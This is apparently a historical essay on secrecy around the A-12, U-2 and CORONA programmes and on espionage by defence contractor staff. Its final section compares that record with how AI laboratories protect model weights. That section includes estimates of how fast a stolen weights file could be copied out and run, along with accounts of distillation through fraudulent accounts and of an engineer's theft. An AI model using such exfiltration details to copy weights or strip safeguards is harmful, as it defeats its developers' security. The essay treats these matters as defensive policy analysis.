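Kenneth Collins, one of the CIA's pilots, was testing a navigation system in heavy cloud when his instruments began to give impossible readings for speed and height. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and went into an inverted spin. He ejected at about 25,000 feet and landed unhurt near Wendover, Utah.

The flight was slow and low by the A-12's standards, so Collins was wearing an ordinary flight suit and did not have to explain a silver pressure suit to whoever found him. The press was told that an F-105, a common Air Force fighter-bomber, had crashed. Recovery crews removed the wreckage in two days, and security officers identified the witnesses and made them sign secrecy agreements. Collins volunteered to take a truth drug in case it might help him remember more. Investigators eventually found that ice had blocked the tube used to measure airspeed.

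The cover story held up much better than the one after the 1955 transport crash, which the commander at Indian Springs had contradicted. This time the story was ready and matched what reporters could check. But asking witnesses to sign secrecy agreements about an ordinary fighter gave them reason to think it was probably something else. The method worked for one crash in a thinly populated part of Utah, though the project could not count on the next one happening somewhere so remote. Two more A-12s crashed in July 1964 and December 1965, both beside the runway at Groom Lake, and the press never heard about either.

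### The argument over disclosure

In late 1962 the Defense Department began to consider revealing part of the programme. The Air Force had ordered its own versions, first an interceptor called the YF-12A and then a reconnaissance aircraft, and officials could not publicly explain the growing cost. Announcing the interceptor would account for both the money and any sightings, and would make a crash less awkward.

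Killian and Land objected because disclosure might help Soviet engineers prepare defences before the A-12 had flown a mission, although in 1956 they had urged Bissell to admit the truth if the Soviet Union ever brought down a U-2. In January 1963 they and John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as the CIA's director, persuaded President Kennedy to wait.

That autumn the argument for disclosure grew stronger for commercial reasons. Congress was discussing government support for a supersonic airliner, and several of Kennedy's advisers pointed out that Lockheed had received a $700 million head start. On 29 November McCone gave President Johnson figures that add up to the same total, $400 million already spent on the aircraft and another $300 million still needed. Lockheed's competitors could not ask for access to research that they did not know the public had paid for. The main commercial effect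 of secrecy on the U-2 had been to spare Lockheed a competition, but on the A-12 it could have tilted an entirely civilian competition in Lockheed's favor.

Improvements in Soviet radar removed the last objection to an announcement. By 1962 American intelligence knew about TALL KING, a Soviet radar with a computer that could weigh separate echoes and pick out those from something high and very fast. Rodgers had expected that task to be too hard for a human operator. Soviet engineers were improving their radars anyway and needed no leak to do so, and better automatic tracking happened to undo the assumption on which the CIA had chosen the aircraft. By February 1964 McCone no longer hoped to send the A-12 over the Soviet Union undetected, and he agreed to an announcement.

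On 29 February President Johnson told reporters that the United States had developed "an advanced experimental jet aircraft, the A-11", which had flown at more than 2,000 miles an hour and above 70,000 feet. He said A-11s were at Edwards Air Force Base in California for tests as long-range interceptors. Kelly Johnson had drafted the statement, and he chose the name because the A-11 was a rejected design from before the work to reduce the radar echo.

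The aircraft and its speed were real, but no A-11 existed, and none of the interceptors was at Edwards yet. Pilots rushed two of them there from Groom Lake, and the aircraft were still so hot when they entered their new hangar that they set off the fire sprinklers. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the government had already cancelled the interceptor. This must be wrong, since Robarge dates the cancellation to 1968 and an Air Force crew set a world speed record in one in May 1965.

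The President had revealed that a Mach 3 aircraft existed, but kept secret its use for reconnaissance, the CIA's sponsorship and the features that reduced its radar echo. Before the announcement, the CIA briefed people who had left the project, including Dulles and Bissell, so that they would not think they were now free to talk. Aerospace companies that received the technology had to accept the same secrecy rules as Lockheed. In July the President also announced the SR-71, the Air Force's reconnaissance version, after which the public knew that Lockheed built a spy plane of this kind. Only the A-12 and its ownership were still secret.

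The partial disclosure gave the CIA a better cover story. When Walter Ray died on 5 January 1967 after a faulty gauge caused his A-12 to run out of fuel, the Air Force announced that an SR-71 was missing with a civilian pilot. Anyone who found the wreckage or remembered the black aircraft would have had little reason to doubt the announcement.

### Twenty-nine missions

Defense Secretary McNamara told McCone in July 1962 that he doubted the A-12 would ever fly a mission. He was nearly right, because Eisenhower and Kennedy had both said publicly that the United States would not fly over the Soviet Union again, and satellites were taking over that work. When the CIA declared the aircraft ready in November 1965, officials had still not agreed on where to send it.

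The CIA proposed basing the A-12 on Okinawa to photograph China and North Vietnam. The 303 Committee, the group of senior officials that reviewed sensitive intelligence operations, turned the idea down repeatedly through 1966, which left the aircraft idle. Officials at State and Defense thought the risks outweighed the value of the photographs, partly because basing the aircraft on Okinawa would almost certainly reveal it to the Japanese.

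In May 1967 planners proposed using the A-12 to attract the attention of Soviet radar crews instead of avoiding it. The aircraft would fly down the Baltic, close to Leningrad but outside Soviet airspace, in the hope that the crews would switch on the radars of a new and poorly understood missile system near Tallinn. A U-2 farther out to sea could then pick up the signals. Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan, and it went no further.

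The A-12 flew its first operational missions during the Vietnam War. Officials feared that North Vietnam might secretly bring in missiles that could strike the South, so on 16 May 1967 Johnson approved flights from Okinawa. Mele Vojvodich flew the first mission on 31 May, taking off in heavy rain, and photographed 70 of the 190 known anti-aircraft missile sites in North Vietnam. By mid-July analysts had enough photographs to conclude that the missiles officials had feared were not there.

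Pilots flew 29 missions in a year: 24 over North Vietnam, two over the area where Cambodia, Laos and South Vietnam meet, and three over North Korea. A single pass over North Vietnam took about 12 and a half minutes. Radar detected the aircraft beginning with the third mission. In the closest anyone came to bringing down an A-12, missile crews fired at least six missiles at Dennis Sullivan's aircraft on 30 October 1967. Several exploded behind it, and mechanics later found a piece of metal in its right wing.

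The most valuable flight was probably the one on 26 January 1968, three days after North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*. Jack Weeks photographed the ship in a bay near Wonsan, and analysts found no sign that North Korea was preparing for war. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, later said the President had been considering air strikes and dropped the idea once he knew where the ship and crew were.

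By then the government had decided to retire the aircraft. In November 1965 the Bureau of the Budget had asked why the country needed two fleets of almost identical planes, and on 28 December 1966, five months before the first mission, Johnson approved closing the CIA's fleet. Helms correctly argued that the A-12 flew higher and faster and had a better camera. He also argued that the government should keep a covert reconnaissance force under civilian control. In the autumn of 1967 the A-12 and the Air Force's SR-71 flew the same routes in a competition, but the evaluators could not choose between them because the SR-71 also carried radar and electronic sensors. The Air Force's orders had helped to lower the cost of developing the A-12, but they had also created its replacement. Johnson confirmed the decision on 21 May 1968. Two weeks later the pilot Jack Weeks disappeared on a test flight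 over the Pacific. The remaining A-12s went to Lockheed's hangars at Palmdale that June, and the pilots' wives learned what their husbands had been doing at a medal ceremony the same month.

### What the secrecy was worth

Secrecy kept other countries from studying the A-12's shape and materials for some years. This may have had lasting value, though it is hard to quantify, because Lockheed and others built on the work in later aircraft that were much harder to detect. Secrecy did not protect the mission for which the CIA had ordered the aircraft. That mission ended because presidents would not risk another Powers affair, satellites improved, and Soviet radar caught up while the A-12 was still in testing.

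Hiding the CIA's role had a purpose in 1954, when Eisenhower did not want uniformed Americans flying over Russia. But it made little difference who employed the pilots flying over North Vietnam, which American bombers were attacking every week. CIA analysts had advised in 1965 that Hanoi would attach little extra significance to the flights and that Moscow would soon have a fairly complete picture of them.

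The SR-71 is the closest thing to a test of whether such an aircraft's existence had to be secret. It had the same basic design and builder as the A-12, but President Johnson had announced it in 1964, more than three years before it first flew over enemy territory. Air Force crews began flying it over North Vietnam on 21 March 1968 and took over the A-12's work. According to Robarge, the two types together flew nearly 3,600 missions over almost 25 years, and hundreds of attempts to shoot them down all failed. Their speed and height protected them whether or not the public knew they existed.

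## How long each secret lasted and who broke it, 1960 to 2013

President Johnson's announcement in February 1964 revealed that the A-12 existed but not who owned it. The secrets of the U-2 and CORONA also came out in stages, and the Soviet Union sometimes learned part of a secret years before American voters did. In the table below, "by" marks the latest likely date, because some people may have known earlier. "No firm date" means that the histories and released documents do not establish the date.

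| Programme and audience | Existence | Purpose | Sponsor | Design | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2: Soviet Union | May 1956, press announcement | July 1956, radar | May 1960, captured pilot | height from 1956, radar; the rest May 1960, wreckage | May 1960, film in the wreckage |
| U-2: American public | May 1956, press announcement | May 1960, shootdown | May 1960, shootdown | March 1958, magazine drawings | October 1962, photographs of Cuba |
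| U-2: Congress | four members from 1956, briefings | the same four; the rest May 1960 | the same four; the rest May 1960 | no firm date | no firm date |
| CORONA: Soviet Union | December 1958, announcement of Discoverer | by December 1961, press and deduction | no firm date | film return by December 1961; camera by 1995 | by 1995, official release |
| CORONA: American public | December 1958, announcement of Discoverer | by 1962, press | by 1995, official release | by 1995, official release | by 1995, official release |
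| CORONA: Congress | December 1958, announcement of Discoverer | no firm date | no firm date | no firm date | no firm date |
| A-12: Soviet Union | by February 1964, President's statement | by July 1964, SR-71 announcement | no firm date | partly in 1964, from the interceptor version | no firm date |
| A-12: American public | February 1964, President's statement | July 1964, for the SR-71 only | by 2002, released documents | partly in 1964, from the interceptor version | by 2002, released documents |
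| A-12: Congress | by February 1964, President's statement | by July 1964, SR-71 announcement | no firm date | no firm date | no firm date |

The Soviet government knew that the U-2 was a spy plane almost four years before the American public and all but four members of Congress did. The dates for the A-12 are the least certain, because nobody outside Moscow knows what Soviet officers had learned from satellites or agents before the President's public statement.

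### What Moscow made of Discoverer

On 2 March 1959, two days after the first Discoverer launch, an East German radio commentator told listeners that the satellite carried cameras to spy on the Soviet Union. The CIA translated the talk in *Discoverer I Points Up U.S. War Aims* (Seidel 1959). Discoverer I had no camera, so Seidel was guessing or making propaganda, but the programme was in fact meant to photograph the Soviet Union.

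Vysotskiy, a Soviet engineer general, was much better informed. He wrote an article on American space weapons (Vysotskiy, 1962) for the top-secret edition of the Soviet journal *Military Thought*, which went to press on 29 December 1961. A CIA source obtained a copy, and the agency circulated a translation in September 1962. Vysotskiy called the Discoverers "experimental reconnaissance satellites". He knew that the camera sat in the rocket's second stage and that the film came down by parachute in a container from the nose. He counted 25 satellites in orbit and 11 containers returned.

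Vysotskiy's count of eleven capsules matches the American record. The CIA's figures show ten film capsules recovered by January 1962, and Discoverer XIII's capsule of test instruments makes eleven. Vysotskiy assumed that all eleven had contained film, a mistake that someone inside the programme could have corrected. He probably took the number from the Air Force's public announcements. He credited the Air Force with the work and did not mention the CIA, but this proves little about what Soviet intelligence knew, because it may not have told the readers of a military journal everything.

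American readers had many of the same clues. In June 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* described a spy satellite project so like CORONA that Bissell asked his staff how much of the secret the magazine had printed. James Cunningham reassured him that the writer had mixed a few facts with speculation and "obvious deduction". In March 1962 the London *Daily Mirror* reported that a Discoverer had photographed Soviet rocket bases from 300 miles up. The *New York Daily News* also discussed the satellites that month and said it hoped the Pentagon would keep them secret "as long as it pleases".

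### Silence about an open secret

Officials had a diplomatic reason for silence. An intelligence estimate of August 1960, published in Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007), concluded that acknowledging the satellites would force the Soviet Union to react. Richard Leghorn, whose company was building CORONA's camera, had argued for openness in 1959 because he thought secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, the "worst possible" light for them politically. Moscow stopped objecting publicly in 1963, without any American admission. That is consistent with the estimate, but the government never tried Leghorn's approach, so nobody can say whether openness would have worked as well.

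Secrecy about launches caused the United States some embarrassment abroad. In 1962 the British magazine *Flight* noticed that the country had left two military launches off a list it gave the United Nations, and Ambassador Adlai Stevenson had to admit an "inadvertent omission". The magazine also complained that the Pentagon had banned all mention of names such as Discoverer and then classified the ban.

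The rules also hampered people who worked with the photographs. In January 1962 the Pentagon's senior representative at the CIA's photographic centre complained that Strategic Air Command and other users could not learn about a new CORONA camera before its pictures reached them. He wrote that national security had already suffered for "a very questionable security requirement". By 1966 many officials without clearances knew about the satellites anyway. A State Department representative suggested briefing them at an ordinary level of secrecy, so that they would know what not to say in public. The committee in charge of reconnaissance refused. The fact that the government photographed other countries from space remained classified until 1978.

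### The official disclosures

The government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret coordinator of the satellite programmes, in September 1992, 31 years after setting it up. On 22 February 1995, more than 34 years after CORONA returned its first film, President Clinton signed an executive order releasing the early satellite photographs, which CIA's *CORONA*, a volume of documents on the programme, reprints. Some information was already public, since Richelson had published a book on American spy satellites in 1990.

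The U-2 took longer to declassify. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998) is a censored edition of a history that the CIA circulated internally in 1992. Richelson requested a fuller version in 2005 and received it in 2013, after the CIA approved its release on 25 June. The fuller version named Groom Lake and Area 51 and included a map. News outlets around the world reported that the CIA had finally admitted that the base existed, although the Atomic Energy Commission had announced its construction in May 1955.

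Chris Pocock, who had written two books on the U-2 since 2000, found that they already contained nearly all the newly released information. His sources were interviews and documents that the CIA and other agencies had released separately. By 2013, therefore, the remaining secrecy hid little of the programme from anyone who wanted to study it. The censors had even cut the words "by far the most accurate" from a sentence in which the CIA's historians praised an earlier book of his.

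### Christopher Boyce and the black vault

Every firm date in the table comes from radar, wreckage, the press or an official statement. No court has convicted an employee of Lockheed or its suppliers of selling the secrets of these three programmes. But in the 1970s employees of other contractors did sell secrets, including those of later spy satellites.

TRW of Redondo Beach, California, built CIA satellites that eavesdropped on Soviet missiles and defence installations. In July 1974 it hired Christopher Boyce, a 21-year-old college dropout, as a clerk on about $140 a week. Boyce's father, a former FBI agent, was a friend of the TRW security manager who gave Boyce the job. By December Boyce had a Top Secret clearance and a post in the "black vault", where TRW exchanged coded messages with the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), these messages convinced him that the United States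 was deceiving its Australian allies and meddling in their elections.

From March 1975 to December 1976, Boyce photographed or carried out documents, including papers on the satellites, and his school friend Daulton Lee sold them to Soviet intelligence officers in Mexico City. Boyce also photographed code cards for the cipher machines before operators were due to use them.

A Department of Defense review of contractor security (1984) recounts that Mexican authorities detained Lee for acting suspiciously outside the Soviet embassy and found classified material on him. Lee then implicated Boyce, whom TRW had not caught, and the FBI arrested both in January 1977. Boyce had already resigned from TRW and planned to return to college and then find a sensitive government job.

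Boyce later described the vault to a Senate subcommittee in a statement reprinted in *Senate Testimony* (1985). He and his colleagues drank there during working hours and mixed daiquiris in the blender meant for destroying code cards. They had a locksmith alter the combination so their supervisors could not walk in. Boyce took papers out in the satchel he used for buying the office's alcohol. He once returned a stack hidden under the soil of a potted plant, which a security guard carried in for him. He remembered only two government inspections. During one, the inspector looked closely at a packet of codes that Boyce had opened and badly resealed, but complained about something else.

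As a convicted spy, Boyce had an interest in blaming his employer, but he had made the same complaint at his trial in 1977, when he testified that "security at TRW was a joke", according to the press report *Boyce/Lee Case*. He also removed documents more than a dozen times without anyone stopping him.

The special secrecy of the TRW vault made Boyce's theft easier. The guards at the door were not cleared to go inside, and they warned the staff whenever the security director was coming. Boyce said TRW had in effect "compartmentalized" security away. Managers at the Skunk Works and the hidden CORONA plant had worked among the people they trusted, but the TRW clerks who handled the secrets were almost unsupervised.

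*Boyce's Espionage Delayed SALT, Compromised U.S., Moynihan Says* reports that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later told CBS that Boyce had made the satellites "useless" and had done as much as anything to defeat the 1979 arms treaty with Moscow. Moynihan probably overstated the effect on the treaty, which President Carter asked the Senate to set aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### William Bell and his tennis partner

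William Bell, a radar engineer, had worked at Hughes Aircraft in Los Angeles for 25 years when he met Marian Zacharski in 1977. Bell had recently gone through a divorce, a bankruptcy and the death of a son. Zacharski, who lived in the same apartment complex, sold Polish machine tools and secretly worked for Polish intelligence. For most of a year the two men only played tennis.

In 1978 Zacharski paid Bell about $5,000 for introductions to aerospace companies, then asked for the Hughes staff newspaper and other unclassified material. Bell went on to supply documents marked Confidential and, that autumn, a Secret proposal he had written. "I was proud of it," he testified. Zacharski gave Bell $12,000 towards buying his apartment and paying his tax debts, and a film camera that could photograph documents frame by frame. Between November 1979 and April 1981 Bell made four trips to Austria and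 Switzerland to meet Polish officers, bringing film of documents he had photographed at home.

He sold them many secrets, including details of a tank radar whose signal an enemy would struggle to recognise. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982), the CIA said he had passed on more than 20 highly classified reports about future weapons. The payments described at the trial came to just over $100,000.

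The Defense Department's account suggests that Bell's foreign trips helped put him under suspicion. A book chapter published by CrimeReads instead attributes his exposure to a CIA agent inside Polish intelligence. The FBI then watched Bell and Zacharski for 250 days without gathering much evidence. On 23 June 1981 an FBI agent showed Bell a newspaper article about a Polish diplomat who had defected, though the diplomat was not the source of the information about Bell. Bell asked, "Did he mention me?" and soon confessed.

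The later account is more convincing because the government had a strong reason to leave the agent out of its public version in 1984. The later account also makes Hughes look worse. The company searched people at random as they left the plant but never caught Bell with a document. It kept no individual record of Confidential papers, so nobody knows which ones he took. John Palevich, the CIA officer who handled the agent, said that without a source Zacharski "would've gotten away with everything".

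### William Kampiles of the CIA

The CIA's own staff could be just as careless. William Kampiles, a 23-year-old junior watch officer, joined the agency in 1977 hoping to become a spy, and left when it would not move him to covert work. He took a copy of the technical manual for the KH-11, a new photographic satellite. According to ClearanceJobs, a website about security work, he carried it out under his coat.

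On 23 February 1978 Kampiles handed part of the manual to a Soviet official in Athens for $3,000. According to appeals judge Cummings's summary of the indictment, he handed over the cover page, table of contents and first section of Copy No. 155. After returning home, he told the CIA about his Soviet contact, apparently hoping that it would hire him as a double agent. FBI agents questioned him for a day and a half that August, and he confessed.

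*CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage* (Zimmer, 1978) reports that the prosecution relied almost entirely on this confession, which the defence said agents had pressured Kampiles into making. CIA officials told the court that the agency had made 350 copies of the manual and could not find sixteen others. Kampiles may have had nothing to do with those, but the CIA could not say who had them.

Officials told reporters that the manual had exposed the satellite's purpose. According to *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a press report of November 1978, Soviet analysts had assumed that the KH-11 did not take photographs, so for more than a year they had not hidden weapons from it. The mistake is understandable, because the KH-11 sent its pictures to the ground by radio, whereas Vysotskiy had identified Discoverer as a spy satellite partly from the film capsules it dropped. The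 officials were anonymous and may have exaggerated, but if they were right, the sale of the manual for $3,000 revealed a purpose that had stayed secret through the launch and more than a year of Soviet tracking.

### Too many people and too few inspectors

The Pentagon set up its 1984 review after the arrest of James Harper, who sold documents on the Minuteman missile to Polish intelligence. His wife worked for the contractor that held the documents. A company official had seen her put a large stack of $100 bills in a safe deposit box but did not report it. The FBI learned of the sales from a Polish intelligence officer.

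By then the problem was far larger than anything Bissell's office had faced. The review counted nearly 14,000 cleared facilities, more than a million contractor employees with clearances and about 16 million classified documents. The government had fewer than 200 inspectors in the field, or one for every 70 facilities. This system did not cover Boyce's vault because the vault belonged to a CIA programme with its own rules. The review recommended a special group of inspectors for such closed programmes, tighter control of after-hours access and a hotline for reporting breaches. Boyce independently proposed to the Senate a hotline that would send complaints to the government, not the company.

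Background checks were also weak. Boyce said that investigators spoke to friends of his parents but to none of his own, any of whom could have told them what he thought of the CIA. Nobody interviewed him either. General Richard Stilwell told the same subcommittee that when the Pentagon tested interviews with applicants in 1981, it uncovered almost three times as much unfavourable information. U.S. News & World Report's *Pentagon's Porous Security Shield* (1985) reports that Bell's clearance was 28 years old and nobody had renewed it. Stilwell estimated that 279,000 people with Top Secret clearances were due for a new check, but the department was limited to 40,000 checks a year.

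These findings do not show that contractors keep secrets worse than governments do. Kampiles, for example, stole his manual from CIA headquarters. But contractors do have a particular weakness. A company with plenty of cleared employees is better placed to win the next secret contract, which Stilwell said gave firms a powerful incentive to request clearances for as many people as possible.

### Spies nobody found

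No employer's security staff discovered any of these four spies. Lee attracted attention outside an embassy, Kampiles reported his own meetings, and Polish intelligence officers exposed Bell and Harper. Each might have continued spying for years if he had had a more careful partner, been a little less ambitious, or sold to a service the CIA had not penetrated.

A spy who is never caught usually leaves no public record, so the absence of a known traitor at Lockheed is weaker evidence than it seems. As an invented example, suppose there was originally a 20 per cent chance that a programme contained a spy, and that investigators would have found a spy half the time. Finding none lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. If they would have found a spy only a quarter of the time, it falls only to about 16 per cent. The lack of a known spy is therefore reassuring only if the methods of detection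 were good, and in the 1970s they were poor.

Zacharski asked Bell for particular reports by their document numbers, and when Bell asked where he had got the numbers, Zacharski just smiled. He may have had another source in the industry whom nobody found. He could also have copied the numbers from the reference lists in reports Bell had already given him, or from a catalogue of defence research.

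### The Soviet side and the missing pages

Soviet memoirs help most with American secrets that the Soviet Union uncovered without spies. After the Cold War, officers such as Orlov could write about the U-2 with some pride. But intelligence services protect their agents' names long after the agents die, and Russia has not opened its files on them to historians. Vysotskiy's article is available only because the CIA had its own spy. Soviet sources are therefore likely to make radar look more important than treachery, whichever mattered more.

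The American record also has gaps. In 2013 the CIA was still withholding up to 85 entries in the index of its U-2 history, Iran's name in a list of countries that had hosted the plane, and paragraphs on 1957 flights from Norway, which Norwegian government historians had already described. It also had not yet released a 16-volume internal history. The agency's historian told Pocock that the delay was partly due to "multiple equities", meaning other organisations also had a say in what to publish.

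The most interesting gap concerns the U-2 unit that the CIA ran with Nationalist Chinese pilots on Taiwan. Several pages on the unit's work in 1966 and 1967 are blank. Pocock writes in his notes for Richelson that the CIA suspected a spy inside the unit, and he thinks the blank pages may discuss this.

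## How privately owned AI laboratories compare, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that American companies would soon build artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and that they were guarding the work no better than an ordinary start-up would. Fortune (2025) likened his aim to that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose "Long Telegram" of 1946 alerted Washington to the Soviet threat.

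Many of the proposals that followed took the Manhattan Project as their model. SCSP, a Washington policy group, called for "moonshot" programmes of that kind in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China formally recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. But private companies build the most capable AI models with their own managers, staff and premises, much as Lockheed built the U-2, so the Cold War contractors are the closer precedent for how well a company can keep a secret that matters to a government.

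### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The US Army owned its main plants, but contractors ran much of the project. DuPont operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Army policed the main plants with its own security officers and wartime legal powers, but Soviet intelligence still had at least three sources at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass.

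In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He does not insist on state ownership either, and expects the project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his forecasts, found that the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, although his deadline has not yet passed.

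### Staff, money and customers

| | Manhattan Project | U-2 | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | US Army, with contractors | Lockheed, for the CIA | private companies |
| People | about 130,000 at peak | 600 in Lockheed's two plants | thousands at each of the largest |
| Who paid | Congress | the CIA, from secret funds | investors and customers |
| Customers | one | the CIA and the Air Force | hundreds of millions of users |
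| On public sale | nothing | nothing | chatbots, coding tools and other uses of the models |
| Sites | Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Hanford and others | a factory building and a desert base | city offices and many data centres |

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the *Financial Times*. The planned number is close to Lockheed's peak workforce of nearly 8,000 on the A-12 and its Air Force versions. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, about as many as Kelly Johnson had on his design team for the U-2. But he also estimates that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to their most valuable secrets.

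The largest financial difference is that the US government pays for very little of the work. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing over several years, according to the filing for its public share sale, reviewed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those commitments are more than 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic that is at most 0.14 per cent of what it had raised.

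A government that pays so little has less influence over a company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Lockheed's managers also hesitated before taking on the U-2, but once they agreed, the CIA paid for the aircraft and could settle most questions with Johnson by telephone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes no comparable role for the government. A trust elects most of the board, and the seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

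Private money also brings disclosure. Richard Leghorn could tell almost none of Itek's investors that the company was designing the CORONA camera. Anthropic's filing contains 94 pages on risks, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year. A listed company can keep technical details secret, but its shareholders would have a strong claim against it if it hid a whole product line or the loss of its main asset.

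Selling to the public gives AI laboratories a security problem that Lockheed never had. A foreign power could learn about the U-2 by watching it fly, but it could not pay to use one. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Anyone can question a public model and train another one on the answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the model's abilities without copying the model itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

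### Turnover, publishing and suppliers

AI researchers change employers often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Many of those who leave join a competitor and take what they remember with them. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's paper on its Gemini model and offered them senior posts. Long-serving employees can also betray their employer. William Bell had worked at Hughes Aircraft for 25 years when he began selling its secrets.

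Aschenbrenner writes that the laboratories also published nearly everything until about 2022, which helps explain why so many companies could build good models. The leading ones have since stopped publishing their main advances, but Harris and Harris found Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source" on what was coming next. At Lockheed, Johnson recruited engineers who already worked on military aircraft and did not expect to publish.

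The CIA worried that suppliers might learn about its secret projects from orders such as the one for the U-2's altimeters. An order for AI chips reveals little about the model that will run on them, but Harris and Harris worry that a supplier might tamper with the parts it sells. They report that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, some of which an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years.

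A laboratory also cannot put all its valuable material in one remote place, because it trains a model in one set of data centres and then copies the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to others that serve customers. Aschenbrenner points out that those other data centres need the same protection and will probably be the larger group. The CIA had a similar problem once the U-2s left Groom Lake for foreign bases, but a photograph of a parked U-2 did not give a spy a working copy of the aircraft.

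Of the five layers of secrecy, a laboratory cannot hide its existence, its purpose or who pays for it, and it sells the product. It can hide part of the design: the weights, the training methods and whatever it has not yet released. The Cold War programmes kept their designs secret longer than most of the other layers, which is encouraging for the laboratories, but the design of an AI model is much easier to copy.

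### Stealing a plane and stealing a model

The Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 and captured both the wreckage and the pilot. It ordered the Beriev design bureau to build a copy, the S-13, but cancelled the project in 1962 before the aircraft flew. Someone who stole the A-12's drawings would still have had to find out why welds made in summer failed and why cadmium-plated wrenches made bolt heads drop off. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and separate the plutonium before it could test its own bomb in 1949.

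A thief could use a stolen AI model's weights without building a factory. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The file would be one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and the thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to run the model. The copy would be as capable as the original from the first day, and the thief could remove its maker's safeguards.

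If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. A thief also needs enough chips. One server could support a small team, but running thousands of copies as automated researchers would take a large data centre.

Stolen weights lose value as well. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A thief who steals a finished model would therefore rarely gain more than a year, unless the model speeds up the thief's own research. Aschenbrenner fears this exception most. He thinks China could use a stolen model that does AI research to catch up at once and then race ahead without safety precautions.

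He also wants to protect training methods, which he calls algorithmic secrets and thinks could help as much as a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in computing power. Someone could explain many of them in an hour's conversation. They are closer to what Johnson's engineers knew, except that a rival with enough chips could apply them within months.

### How secure the laboratories are

In 2024 RAND, the same institute that had warned the Air Force about a surprise attack in the 1950s, published a report on protecting model weights. It described 38 ways to steal them and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

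| Level | Attackers a laboratory should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | organised crime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | routine operations by the most capable intelligence services |
| 5 | the same services when the theft is a top priority |

Google DeepMind adopted a similar scale. According to Aschenbrenner, it admitted in 2024 that it was at the bottom, although he thought its security was perhaps the best of any laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its new model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing traffic. The controls were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state groups, but Anthropic did not claim they could stop the most capable states. The range of attackers they were meant to stop corresponds to about level 3. Companies assess themselves on these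 scales, and outsiders cannot easily check the results.

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied code and documents on the company's AI systems in 2022 and 2023. He pasted the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. Google caught him only after other mistakes, such as starting companies in China, had made people suspicious. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Like Christopher Boyce and Bell, he had permission to read what he took and attracted attention by what he did outside the office.

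Harris and Harris make much broader claims. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher said that colleagues joked about being the leading Chinese AI laboratory. But the interviewees are anonymous, and Harris and Harris give no date or model name for the stolen weights. The CIA did not notice Kampiles's theft until he reported himself, so undiscovered thefts are possible, but we cannot infer from his case how many there have been. Harris and Harris add that most laboratories have improved their security somewhat since 2024.

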